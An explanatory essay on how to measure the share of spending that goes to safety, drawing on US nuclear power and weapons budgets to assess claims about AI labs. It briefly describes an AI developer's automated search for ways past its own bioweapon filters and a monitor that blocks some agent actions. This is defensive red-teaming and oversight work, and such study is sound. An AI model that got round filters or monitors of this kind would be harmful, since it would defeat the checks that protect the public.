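# The share of spending on major technologies that has gone to safety, and what it implies for AI

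## How to measure the share of spending that goes to safety

The safety share of a technology is the spending on its safety divided by the total spending on it, with both terms defined and the period stated. The figure comes up often in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because critics say that AI companies spend an unusually small share on safety and that developers of other dangerous technologies spent far more. Schons, in *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, says that 50–90% of the research and development cost of a drug goes to quality and safety, against "low single-digit percentages" at AI companies. The columnist Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, looks at staff instead of money and writes that, on a rough estimate, the people who work on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

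Both claims may be true, but they measure very different things. Schons's drug figure includes clinical trials, animal experiments and the overhead of good manufacturing practice. Clinical trials test both whether a drug works and whether it does harm, so only part of their cost is safety spending in a strict sense. Olson's comparison is much narrower and covers people in safety-oriented roles. Anyone comparing AI with past technologies has to decide what to count as safety, and what to divide it by, before looking at any numbers.

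### What counts as safety spending

Four kinds of spending can go into the numerator. *Safety research* is work done mainly to learn how a technology can cause harm and how to prevent it, such as an experiment on how reactor fuel behaves when cooling stops. *Testing and assurance* covers the trials, inspection, quality control and certification used to check whether a particular product is safe enough to use. *Built-in safety spending* pays for protective features built into the product, such as a reactor's containment building or a car's airbags. *Oversight spending* is what regulators and other outside bodies spend on checking a technology. Much of it is recorded in government accounts, so it will not appear in a company's own books.

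*Deferred safety cost* is money spent later on accidents, retrofits, compensation or clean-up because nobody prevented the harm earlier. It should be counted separately from safety spending. For example, a chemical company might save $5 million by leaving out a valve, then pay $500 million to clean up the resulting leak. If the clean-up counted as safety spending, the company would appear to have spent a hundred times as much on safety as a competitor that bought the valve. Retrofits are hard to classify because they correct an old omission and also protect people from then on.

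Safety spending is often measured as a share of research and development (R&D), so it matters which tests count as R&D. The *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a guide for national statisticians from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, counts work as R&D only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. It excludes routine tests, even when R&D staff carry them out, and routine compliance with public inspection and regulation. By convention, the three phases of clinical trials before a drug's approval can count as R&D, but trials after approval count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance. If a drug company and a factory spend the same amount on checking their products, the drug company will therefore look more careful when that spending is measured against R&D, because its pre-approval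 trials are included and the factory's routine safety inspections are not.

AI safety work includes all four kinds of spending. A model, the trained program behind a product such as a chatbot, can act against its developer's intentions or help a user do harm. Researchers study why this happens, try training methods that might prevent it, and examine what happens inside models as they run. Before release, testers check whether a model could, for example, help someone make a weapon. They also attack its safeguards to find gaps, which is called red-teaming.

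*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), from the AI developer Anthropic, describes an automated system the company built to look for ways past the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. Anthropic compared the system with the programmes in which it paid outsiders for such discoveries between April and September 2026. Building the system was safety research, running it on the next model would be testing, and the filters themselves are built-in safety spending.

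Monitoring AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, is a running cost of the product, closer to a safety feature than to research. IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) says that Anthropic runs a system that checks an agent's actions before they happen, and that it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company also plans to embed independent evaluators on its premises. Spending by the evaluators' organisations on this work would count as oversight.

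### Safety and reliability

Much engineering spending goes into making things work dependably, but only some of it should count as safety spending. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that reliability and safety are different properties. Reliability is the probability that a system does what its designers specified, over a given time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. Leveson gives the example of a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the surroundings. Spare pumps that keep the production line running make such a plant more reliable but don't protect the people who live nearby. Protecting them requires equipment that captures the toxins, which may add nothing to output.

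Making equipment more reliable can even make it less safe. Leveson points out that a stronger pressure tank will burst less often but may do more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure. The accounts would show the thicker steel as a protective measure whether or not it reduced the overall risk.

The safety share is only a rough measure of effort, so a high share doesn't prove that a technology is safe. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, rank redundancy (duplicate parts that take over when one fails) and add-on protection systems among the most costly and least effective ways to design for safety. The most cost-effective methods often make a design simpler, for instance by replacing a hazardous material with a harmless one. If an engineer does that early, the work may barely appear in a safety budget. Spending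 on protection can also cause accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

### What to divide by

R&D spending is the natural denominator for questions about research priorities. It is a fairly small part of spending in industries that mostly build and operate things, so using it tends to produce high safety shares. It is also hard to measure for big projects. The OECD warns that funders of defence and aerospace work often cannot separate R&D from their other spending. For the first of a new line of nuclear power stations, only the extra cost due to its experimental nature should count as R&D, and the rest as ordinary construction.

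Safety spending can be measured as a share of total programme cost, capital cost or sales. Total programme cost, from the first studies to operation, suits a state project in which one agency pays for nearly everything. Capital cost, the price of building a plant, suits an industry whose main protective features are made of concrete and steel, but it leaves out decades of inspection and maintenance. Sales are useful because companies publish them, but they rise and fall with demand, so a company's safety share can drop in a good year even if it has not cut safety spending.

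Staff numbers are useful where budgets are secret, but a headcount gives the same weight to a researcher with a laptop and one who uses thousands of chips. This matters a great deal in AI because the largest cost for leading developers is compute, the computing capacity used to train, study and run models. Safety's share can also be measured in compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic put safety work at about 6% of its AI R&D compute. According to IT之家, the company cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so a share of compute does not show the whole safety effort. If that is right, safety will look smaller as a share of compute than as a share of staff at the same company.

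The share of compute that goes to safety depends on which compute is counted. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the industry research group Epoch AI, separates the compute a developer uses for R&D from what it uses for inference, which means running models for users. It also separates the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns, since some developers rent most of theirs. In an economic model, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes a developer that puts 50% of its compute into building more capable models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers. Safety research then gets 5% of all compute but about 9% of research compute (5 parts in 55). Both percentages follow from the model's assumptions, so neither is evidence about a real company.

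### An invented example

A hypothetical programme costs $1,000 million in all, of which $200 million is R&D. The R&D budget includes $10 million for safety research and $90 million for testing. Another $150 million, outside the R&D budget, goes to protective equipment.

| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of R&D ($200 million) | Share of the whole programme ($1,000 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
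| Safety research only | $10 million | 5% | 1% |
| Safety research and testing | $100 million | 50% | 10% |
| Safety research, testing and protective equipment | $250 million | No valid figure | 25% |

The programme's safety share is 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, depending on the definition, so a critic who quotes 1% and a manager who quotes 50% are both correct. One cell has no valid figure because the protective equipment is outside the R&D budget. Counting it anyway would mean dividing $250 million of safety spending by a $200 million R&D budget, which gives an impossible 125%. The same mistake is harder to spot in real accounts, where the result may look plausible. If the protective equipment had cost $50 million, for example, the result would have been 75%.

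### Why real figures are less tidy

Real safety spending often improves the product too, whereas every dollar in the invented programme has one purpose. Factory quality control catches dangerous defects and also cuts waste, and Gan notes that legitimate safety research can make AI models more capable. We can classify such work by its main purpose, but somebody still has to judge what that purpose was, and the people who know best are usually the ones who spent the money.

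Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face the same difficulty in defining capability work. They want to slow AI progress by limiting the compute that companies use to make models more capable. They consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification, so they would rather count harmless work as capability work than let capability work escape the limit. That is sensible for a restriction, but as a method of measurement it would lower the safety share, just as a company would raise the share by counting every doubtful case as safety work.

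Organizations can also relabel work without changing it. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid the capability label. The temptation to relabel would be as strong under a set-aside, a fixed percentage of a budget that a government or company reserves in advance for one purpose. A manager who must show that 10% of the budget goes to safety can start new safety projects or relabel existing work that might pass as safety, and the reported share rises either way. A rising share is therefore weak evidence of more safety work unless the definition stayed fixed and somebody can say what the extra money bought.

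Public agencies publish budgets, but private companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so the historical record is fullest where governments paid. The gap is wide in AI. Anthropic says that the world cannot see what happens inside AI labs, and offers its compute figures as a partial remedy. Company accounts help a little. Gan finds that one frontier developer's accounts for 2026 put at least 73% of its compute spending toward uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure combines safety research with everything else the company does for itself. Figures that companies choose to release are also limited. The EconoTimes figure covers only eight days in July, and the share could change the following week because Anthropic treats its compute as one pool that it can move between uses, according to a company filing that Gan quotes.

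### The rule for comparing figures

Two safety shares are comparable only if they have the same kind of numerator and the same kind of denominator. For example, a containment building's share of a power station's construction cost is no basis for judging whether 6% of research compute is a low share for safety.

Schons's comparison does not yet pass this test. Its drug figure counts clinical trials and factory quality control as safety spending and divides the total by R&D spending. A matching AI figure would have to include all the evaluation developers do before release, the ordinary quality checks of a software company, and tests of how well a model does its job, since clinical trials also test whether drugs work. This would very likely raise the AI share. One could instead limit the drug figure to research on how drugs harm people, which would lower it. Either approach is fair if it is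 applied to both drugs and AI.

The figures for safety spending and total spending also have to cover the same period. An industry that has just had a disaster may spend heavily on retrofits for a few years, and the share from those years is a poor guide to the share during development. Where the records don't provide figures for matching periods, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. For the invented programme, the range is 1% to 25% of total cost.

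## Civilian nuclear power

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms in a reactor core and turns the heat into electricity. Most US plants use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries the heat away. In a loss-of-coolant accident, such as when a large pipe breaks, the water escapes. The chain reaction stops, but the radioactive fuel keeps producing heat, which can melt the core. An emergency cooling system is meant to flood the core before it melts. If the core melts anyway, a containment building of steel and concrete is meant to keep the radioactive material inside.

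From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US government funded much of the country's reactor research, so public budgets show roughly how much went to safety research. Utilities paid for emergency cooling systems and containment buildings when they built plants, so that spending appears in construction costs instead.

### Safety research in the 1960s

Until 1975 one federal agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that the AEC spent more than $30 million a year on safety research for light-water reactors in the mid-1960s, but only about $23 million a year between 1968 and 1971.

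The cut came as utilities were ordering more and larger reactors and AEC experts had begun to doubt whether containment buildings would survive a melted core. In October 1967 a task force under William Ergen, a reactor safety specialist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, concluded that nobody knew enough to be certain the buildings would. The public's main protection was therefore the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested under the conditions of a major accident.

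The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that reviewed licence applications but could not decide them, pressed hardest for more research. In October 1966 it put core melting and emergency cooling at the top of its list of research needs. It also wanted designs that could withstand a melted core even if emergency cooling failed. The Ergen task force, half of whose members came from industry, recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on that problem. Raymond Fraley, the committee's executive secretary, wrote in 1967 that it was difficult to say how much safety margin, if any, the proposed safeguards offered.

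Reactor manufacturers thought much of the research excessive. Theodore Rockwell, who chaired an industry task force on the subject, complained that the AEC spent too much on very unlikely accidents and that results came too slowly to help designers. In February 1968 manufacturers told the committee and AEC officials that their designs were safe enough without major new research. They also resisted taking over more of the cost. They were already paying for their own work on emergency cooling, containment and control rods, which the AEC's budget figures exclude.

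The AEC's regulatory staff, who decided on licences, took a position between the two. They considered existing designs sound and kept approving new plants, but they wanted experimental results as quickly as possible and did not accept that the accidents under study were too unlikely to matter. Walker traces part of the disagreement to the groups' different jobs. The committee only gave advice, so it could raise difficult questions freely, while the staff had to reach decisions without holding up the industry's growth. Manufacturers also had an interest, since they would have to meet any new requirements resulting from the research.

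Experiments in late 1970 strengthened the case for more research. Researchers in Idaho ran four small tests of emergency cooling on a model with an electrically heated core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the same break that had caused the loss of coolant. The model had one cooling loop, while commercial plants had two to four, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But the methods engineers used to predict how those systems would perform had not predicted this result. In March 1971, the head of the regulatory staff told the advisory committee that his staff was uncertain where it stood.

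### Why money moved to the breeder reactor

Milton Shaw, who directed the AEC's Division of Reactor Development and Technology, controlled the safety research budget. His main project was the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses by turning the common form of uranium into plutonium. Light-water reactors depend on a form that makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. AEC officials expected supplies to run out eventually, and they saw the breeder as a nearly unlimited source of energy.

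Shaw cut research on light-water safety and spent more on breeder safety because his budget was tight and his superiors had made the breeder their priority. The Vietnam War and new social programmes were expensive, so the White House's Bureau of the Budget was looking for savings. It asked why safety research should keep growing when the AEC was licensing many reactors as safe. The AEC replied that it had issued construction permits, not operating licences, and that many safety questions were still open. The bureau did not insist on a cut, but it refused the large increases the AEC wanted. The AEC's commissioners and the congressional committee that oversaw the agency wanted rapid progress on the breeder, which had safety problems of its own. Its coolant, liquid sodium, can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

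Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, gives more weight to overconfidence. Rofer, who worked in the reactor division at the Los Alamos laboratory when the AEC closed it, writes that officials thought safety research unnecessary or were content to leave it to industry. Shaw came from the navy's reactor programme, whose reactors had run for a decade without serious trouble. This explanation is compatible with Walker's, since officials who believed light-water reactors were safe would find research on them the easiest to cut. Rofer also suggests that the reactor accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011 might not have happened if research on loss of coolant had continued. That is doubtful, because the research did continue and dominated the federal safety research budget in 1975.

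Safety research made up 3.9% of federal spending on the breeder in fiscal 1969 ($5.2 million of $132.5 million) and 4.9% in fiscal 1970 ($7 million of $144.3 million). The spending totals come from official figures, which give $682 million for 1969 to 1972 as a whole. They include construction and equipment, so safety research would be a larger share of R&D alone. Some of the AEC's general safety programmes probably also covered breeder problems, and counting that work would raise the share further.

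Adding light-water and breeder safety research gives a rough total for all reactors of $28 million in fiscal 1969 and $30 million in fiscal 1970, using Walker's figure of $23 million a year for light-water reactors. That was about 10% of the $277 million in federal spending on all fission research and development in 1969, and 12% of the $253 million in 1970. The rise in share comes partly from the fall in total spending, and it may not be real because the $23 million is an average over several years.

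### LOFT and the regulator's research budget

The AEC's safety research centred on the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho. Researchers planned to begin with electrically heated models, then break a pipe in a working reactor to see whether the emergency cooling system could protect the core. In 1967 they expected to start the tests with nuclear fuel in 1971, but by early 1970 the AEC had put off the main nuclear tests until late 1974.

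Tight budgets were only one cause of the delay. Walker describes poor management by the contractor, the Phillips Petroleum Company, and a change in the purpose of the tests that nearly stopped construction for two years. Shaw's division also insisted on strict quality standards for the reactor. Phillips objected that this made little sense for a machine designed to have an accident, and Shaw replied that poor components could spoil the results. The standards and the delays made LOFT more expensive, so some of the later growth in safety spending bought the same experiments at a higher price.

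The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over regulation in 1975, along with the safety research on existing reactors. The National Academies' *Sponsors of Commercial Nuclear Research and Development*, an appendix to a 1986 report by the US science academies, puts the NRC's research budget at $52 million in fiscal 1975, $209 million in fiscal 1981 and about $108 million in fiscal 1986. (Rofer's statement that the NRC has no funding for safety research is therefore wrong for this period.)

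In March 1979, between the first two of these dates, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant and part of its core melted. Inflation and LOFT explain much of the fourfold rise in the budget, so the accident can account for only part of it.

The appendix gives the utilities' research spending in both current and 1985 dollars. By the same adjustment, the NRC's budget in 1985 dollars rose from about $98 million in 1975 to $255 million in 1981, a factor of 2.6 instead of the factor of four in current dollars. By 1986 it had fallen back almost to its 1975 level.

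LOFT was already under construction in 1969, ten years before the accident. The Idaho laboratory that housed it received $21 million from the NRC in 1975, about 40% of the agency's research money, and $82 million in 1981, or 39%. The laboratory therefore accounts for about $61 million of the $157 million increase, again not adjusted for inflation. Some of that money paid for other work there, so LOFT's share was probably smaller, but the National Academies call LOFT the most expensive item in the NRC's programme over the decade.

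That leaves about three-fifths of the increase. The accident probably caused some of this, since the 1981 budget came two years after it, but the figures for 1975 and 1981 do not show how much of the growth came before March 1979.

The accident had a clearer effect on what researchers studied. Before it, they had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. Afterwards the NRC spent more on studying complicated accidents, the movement of radioactive material through a plant, and the strength of containment buildings during a core melt. In 1966 the advisory committee had already asked for work on core melting. Research on estimating the risk of accidents doubled between 1981 and 1986, even though the total research budget halved.

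LOFT also explains much of the later fall. After the government decided to end the project, Idaho's funding fell by more than $60 million, to under $20 million, or less than 18% of the 1986 budget. The total cut was about $100 million. The NRC also cancelled its research on advanced reactors and cut back its work on waste, earth sciences and the health effects of radiation.

The utilities' own research spending shows no surge after Three Mile Island either. They paid for most of this research through a joint body, the Electric Power Research Institute. In 1985 dollars, the institute's nuclear budget peaked at $76.9 million in 1978, the year before the accident, and fell to $71.2 million in 1979. It nearly returned to its peak in 1983 but was down to $60.9 million in 1985. Only about a third of this research was mainly about safety, so safety work could have grown even though the total did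 not. After the accident, the utilities also set up a separate project on severe accidents, and its cost may not be included in the institute's budget.

### The safety share of research in 1986

A fuller calculation is possible for 1986. The National Academies could count research spending by three sponsors. The Department of Energy planned to spend $182 million on civilian nuclear R&D in fiscal 1986, mostly to develop new kinds of reactor. The NRC's research contracts came to $109 million, and the utilities' institute spent $65.5 million in calendar 1985. The total was $356 million.

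Nearly all the NRC's research was about safety. The appendix puts the safety share of the utilities' institute's research at about a third, or $22 million. Safety research therefore came to about $131 million, or 37% of the total. The appendix also gives a range of 30–35% for the institute, but using either end changes the 37% by less than one percentage point.

| What counts as safety research | Amount | Total | Share |
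|---|---|---|---|
| NRC research and a third of the utilities' research | $131 million | $356 million | 37% |
| The same, plus the Energy Department's "safety" budget | $181 million | $356 million | 51% |
| NRC and utility safety research, with clean-up taken out of the total | $131 million | $317 million | 41% |
| NRC and utility safety research, with enrichment, naval reactors and waste added to the total | $131 million | More than $683 million | Under about 19% |

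The 51% includes about $50 million that the Energy Department budgeted for light-water reactor safety. Most of that money, about $39 million, went to dismantling LOFT (5% of the department's $182 million) and to removing and studying the damaged core at Three Mile Island (about 16.5%). Studying a melted core can teach engineers a good deal about accidents, but removing it is a deferred safety cost. The 51% therefore overstates the share that went to safety research.

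Clean-up is not really R&D either. Excluding its $39 million from the total as well raises the safety share from 37% to 41%.

The lowest figure comes from adding the Energy Department's large programmes in uranium enrichment, naval reactors and highly radioactive waste to the total. Each was bigger than the NRC's safety research, and together they would add more than $327 million and bring the safety share below about 19%. This figure is useful as a lower limit, but it understates the safety share because the numerator leaves out research on naval reactor safety and the part of the waste programme that protects the public.

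The best of these estimates is that safety received about 40% of the three main sponsors' spending on civilian reactor research. It leaves out the companies that built reactors, which kept their research budgets secret. The National Academies believed that these companies spent tens of millions of dollars on safety research, but could not give an exact amount and gave no figure for their total R&D. If safety took less than 40% of the companies' research spending, including them would lower the overall share. Groups of utilities and manufacturers that shared a technical problem spent another $16 million, on subjects such as corrosion and earthquakes. The NRC also paid for at least $10 million of safety research outside its main research office.

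Counting federal spending alone, without the utilities, safety's share rose from about 10% in 1969 to 37% in 1986. Safety research grew from about $28 million to $109 million, while other federal spending on reactors fell from about $249 million to $182 million, even before allowing for inflation. The categories in the two sets of accounts may not match exactly, but the increase in safety's share is too large for that to explain all of it.

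This change partly reflects the industry's decline. According to the National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986), no US utility had ordered a nuclear plant for almost a decade. Existing reactors still needed safety research, but there was less reason to develop new ones. The 1969 share is a better guide to how the government divided its money while the industry was expanding.

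### Who pays for safety research

The National Research Council was not convinced that the industry was doing enough, despite the share of about 40%. It said that companies tend to spend less on research than would be best for society because the results are uncertain, competitors soon learn them, and a large project can cost more than one company can afford. In nuclear power, there were also manufacturers with no new orders, which could not expect to earn back what they spent. Most utilities were too small to pay for major research, and some state regulators had limited the amount utilities could collect from customers to fund it.

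The council recommended that the industry pay for research when it was the main beneficiary, and that the government pay when society stood to gain more. It also wanted the NRC to order companies to do more of the research needed for regulation, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drug companies. The NRC would still pay for research itself when it needed to protect its independence, get results quickly or study a very uncertain problem.

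These arrangements affect how large the safety share appears to be. If the NRC ordered manufacturers to do, at their own expense, $20 million of safety research that it had previously paid for, a calculation based on public budgets would show a fall in safety research even though the same work was being done.

### Safety's share of the cost of a plant

One way to measure built-in safety spending is to add up the cost of equipment that exists mainly to prevent or contain accidents. Another is to estimate how much less a plant would cost without safety rules. The second method also includes the cost of delays, paperwork and rebuilding, but it requires a guess about how companies would have built the plant without those rules.

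*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence for both methods but gives no safety share for a whole plant. Across five decades of US data, it found that construction costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Costs rose even among plants of the same standard design.

One study divided the increase in construction costs for a common reactor design between 1976 and 1987 among 61 types of cost. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, caused 72% of the increase. A government cost database from 1988 lists many reasons for the increase, including new safety rules, design changes during construction, rebuilding, inspections and low morale, but doesn't give a percentage for each. Some of this spending, such as replacing pipes because a rule changed halfway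 through construction, is closer to the cost of adding safety late than to spending on safety in the original design.

The containment building is easier to study because its main purpose is safety, although it also helps support the reactor's steam equipment. Its direct cost (materials, labour and equipment) was only 3–4% of the plant's total cost in 1976 and 1987. Including the building's part of engineering and supervision would raise that share. A complete figure for built-in safety would also need to cover emergency cooling, backup power and many of the controls.

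The direct cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of this increase to safety measures that interfered with construction, such as inspections and quality checks on site. They attribute another 30% to research and development that changed the design, and most of the rest to a decline in construction performance for other reasons.

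The 30% is a share of the increase in the cost of one building, not of the total cost of a nuclear plant. If the cost of a containment building rose from $100 million to $200 million, for example, safety measures on site would account for $30 million. That is 15% of the building's final cost and a much smaller share of the plant's.

The 30% also leaves out some spending on safety. A newer reactor design, the AP1000, uses natural forces such as air flow to cool the reactor in an emergency, so it depends less on operators. This cooling method required a steel shell five times as thick as before, which was the largest cause of the building's cost increase after 1987. Eash-Gates and colleagues count the thicker shell under research and development because the new design was also supposed to be simpler and easier to build. Counting part of the shell's cost as safety would raise safety's share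 of the increase.

Three Mile Island may have affected construction costs more than research budgets. Workers installed far less steel and concrete per hour in 1980 than in 1979. After the accident, the NRC required companies to document their safety practices in more detail, and around the same time it began stationing inspectors permanently at plants. However, interviews with workers suggest that safety rules were only part of the problem. Workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of poor management and organisation. A survey at six plants found that missing materials and tools caused 27% of the lost time.

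### Where the 20–30% figure comes from

People who compare AI with nuclear power sometimes say that safety accounts for 20–30% of a plant's capital cost. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) uses this range to support a 25% safety share for AI, and describes the range as a lower estimate of spending on "safety protocols and procedures."

The post links to two sources for the range. One is report 4833760 in the database of OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific and technical information. The other is Hitachi's answer in a European survey of companies that design small reactors. The post does not explain what either source counts as safety, or whether capital cost includes engineering and supervision. Those details could change the result greatly, because much of the rise in plant costs came from indirect spending. Hitachi's answer about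 a small reactor is also weak evidence of what utilities have paid for large ones.

The 20–30% range is plausible. The direct cost of the containment building alone would be well below 20%, but adding emergency cooling, backup power, quality control and the related engineering could bring the total to that level. Until someone shows which of these the range includes, it is better to treat it as a rough estimate than as a measured share.

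### The cost of regulation at working plants

Safety spending continues after a plant opens. *Putting Nuclear Regulatory Costs in Context* (2017) used company filings to estimate that each plant spent between $7.4 million and $15.5 million a year on regulation, most of it on paperwork. The study was published by the American Action Forum, a US think tank that considers the regulatory burden very high. Its estimate covers the cost of complying with the rules, so it leaves out much of what companies spend on maintaining safety equipment and training operators.

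A 1,000-megawatt plant that runs 90% of the time produces about 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of $30 per megawatt-hour, it would earn about $237 million from sales, and regulation would cost roughly 3% to 7% of that.

The American Action Forum also found $15.7 billion in longer-term regulatory liabilities across the industry, or $219 million per plant. These were mainly for waste disposal, which a plant has to pay for even if it never has an accident.

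## Nuclear weapons

The United States built nuclear weapons for more than four decades and left much of the clean-up for later. Its weapons programme therefore shows that safety spending can look small while a technology is being built, and that the clean-up can cost a lot afterwards. The army's Manhattan Project made the first atomic bombs, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over in 1947, and the Department of Energy has run the programme since 1977.

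### The Manhattan Project's budget

The Manhattan Project needed materials whose atoms split in a very fast chain reaction. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated the rare form of uranium that does this from the common form. Reactors at Hanford, Washington, turned uranium into plutonium, which also works in a bomb. According to the Brookings Institution's *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars.

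| Site or purpose | Cost to the end of 1945 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly enriched uranium) | $1,188 million | 62.9% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 20.6% |
| Special operating materials | $103 million | 5.5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 3.9% |
| Research and development | $70 million | 3.7% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2.0% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1.4% |

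The research and development row leaves out research at the main sites. Adding Los Alamos and the laboratory at Oak Ridge brings research spending to about $171 million, or 9% of the total.

None of the rows is for health or safety, although the project employed doctors and physicists to protect its workers. The army's Medical Section, under the radiologist Stafford Warren, oversaw health at all the sites, and the project's Chicago laboratory had its own Health Division. Their staff set limits on radiation exposure, gave workers badges that recorded their dose, tested their blood and studied the effects of uranium and plutonium on animals. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the project and then for the AEC also injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients without their informed consent, to learn how quickly the body excretes it. The injections were meant as safety research, but they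 put the patients at risk and did not benefit them.

The published breakdown of the Manhattan Project's costs gives no budget for any of this work, so it doesn't show what share went to safety. The money is probably included in the totals for the sites and for research. For scale, 1% of the project's cost would be $19 million, about a quarter of what Los Alamos cost. The cost of built-in safety would be even harder to separate from other spending. For example, Hanford's thick concrete shielding protected workers, but nobody could have run the plants without it.

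### What the whole arsenal cost

The fullest account of later spending is *Atomic Audit* (1998), a study by 11 scholars at Brookings, a Washington think tank. Its editor, Schwartz (1998), estimates in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* that spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 was nearly $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. Expected future costs for dismantling weapons and dealing with waste raise the total to $5.8 trillion. Physics Today's *The Price of Victory in Cold War Is $5.8 Trillion* lists most of the spending categories.

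| Category | Billions of 1996 dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying weapons on aircraft, missiles, submarines and other systems | 3,241 | 55.7% |
| Defending against nuclear attack | 937 | 16.1% |
| Targeting and controlling weapons | 831 | 14.3% |
| Developing, testing and building bombs and warheads | 409 | 7.0% |
| Managing waste and cleaning up | About 366 | 6.3% |
| Dismantling weapons | 31 | 0.5% |
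| Secrecy | 3.1 | 0.05% |
| Compensating victims | 2.1 | 0.04% |
| Oversight by Congress | 1 | 0.02% |

The figure for waste and clean-up is the total minus the other categories. It includes past spending and expected future costs.

Shares of the $5.8 trillion are uncertain because many ordinary ships, aircraft and army units could also use nuclear weapons. The study assigned 15% of the cost of these forces, or $1.2 trillion, to the nuclear programme. Schwartz calls this the biggest unknown, and says using 20% would add $400 billion. This assumption doesn't affect the costs of building the warheads or cleaning up, so comparing those two costs is more reliable than comparing either with the total.

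Spending on the US nuclear arsenal counts as safety spending only if it reduces the harm the arsenal could do by accident or the harm from making it. Spending on defence against nuclear attack, such as air defence and civil defence, doesn't count, because it was meant to protect people from Soviet weapons.

### Preventing accidental and unauthorised detonation

A nuclear weapon must explode when the president orders it to (reliability) and at no other time (safety). The same equipment and staff often serve both requirements. Schwartz puts the combined share of spending on deploying, targeting, controlling and defending against nuclear weapons at 86%. This includes the cost of preventing detonation without a valid order, which he does not list separately.

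The $831 billion for targeting and control can't be used as a measure of safety spending, because it covered intelligence and the communications needed to fight a nuclear war as well as safeguards against unauthorised use. Counting all of it would give a safety share of 14%, but most of that money had little to do with safety. Later budgets also combine safety with other purposes. In 1998 the Department of Energy was spending $4.5 billion a year on "stockpile stewardship", which was meant to keep existing weapons both safe and reliable.

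Some safety improvements came after accidents. In January 1966, a US B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with a refuelling aircraft over Palomares, a village in Spain, and seven airmen died. The ordinary explosives in two of the bombs went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the surrounding farmland. There was no nuclear explosion. In weapons of this type, a full nuclear explosion requires the ordinary explosives to go off in a precise pattern that squeezes the plutonium core.

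After Palomares and a similar crash in Greenland in 1968, US weapons laboratories developed warheads with explosives that are much less likely to go off in a fire or crash. The new warheads were in service by the early 1980s. *Atomic Audit* doesn't separate spending on this built-in safety feature from the rest of the cost of building warheads.

### How Hanford's waste became so expensive

To extract plutonium, workers at Hanford dissolved used reactor fuel in acid, which left a highly radioactive liquid. Stainless steel was scarce during the war, so the project built its underground storage tanks from carbon steel. Schwartz explains that the acid would have eaten through carbon steel, so workers first neutralised it with lye and water. This greatly increased the volume of waste.

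Hanford's radioactive waste tanks were supposed to be temporary, but nobody revisited the decision after the war, and millions of gallons leaked into the ground. The waste reached the groundwater in decades, though officials had insisted for years that it would take centuries. The Department of Energy's *Agency Financial Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) says that Hanford still has about 56 million gallons of waste in 177 tanks.

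Carbon steel may have been a reasonable choice in wartime. Continuing to produce plutonium for decades without a permanent way to deal with the waste was the more expensive mistake. Schwartz argues that the government put production first and could have avoided or greatly reduced many of today's clean-up costs by thinking through the consequences earlier.

### Clean-up compared with production

In 1996 dollars, building the bombs and warheads cost $409 billion, and waste and clean-up came to about $366 billion, or 89 cents for every dollar of production. In 1998, Schwartz similarly expected the cost of clean-up to equal or nearly equal the cost of production.

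About $320 billion of the $366 billion for clean-up was for future years, so the government had spent only about $46 billion by the end of 1996, or 11 cents per dollar of production. It probably spent much of that after 1989, when the Department of Energy created its clean-up office. The Brookings Institution's *Estimated 1998 Spending on U.S. Nuclear Weapons and Weapons-Related Programs* puts the department's spending on waste and clean-up in 1998 at $5.4 billion. At that rate, the department would spend $46 billion in only eight and a half years.

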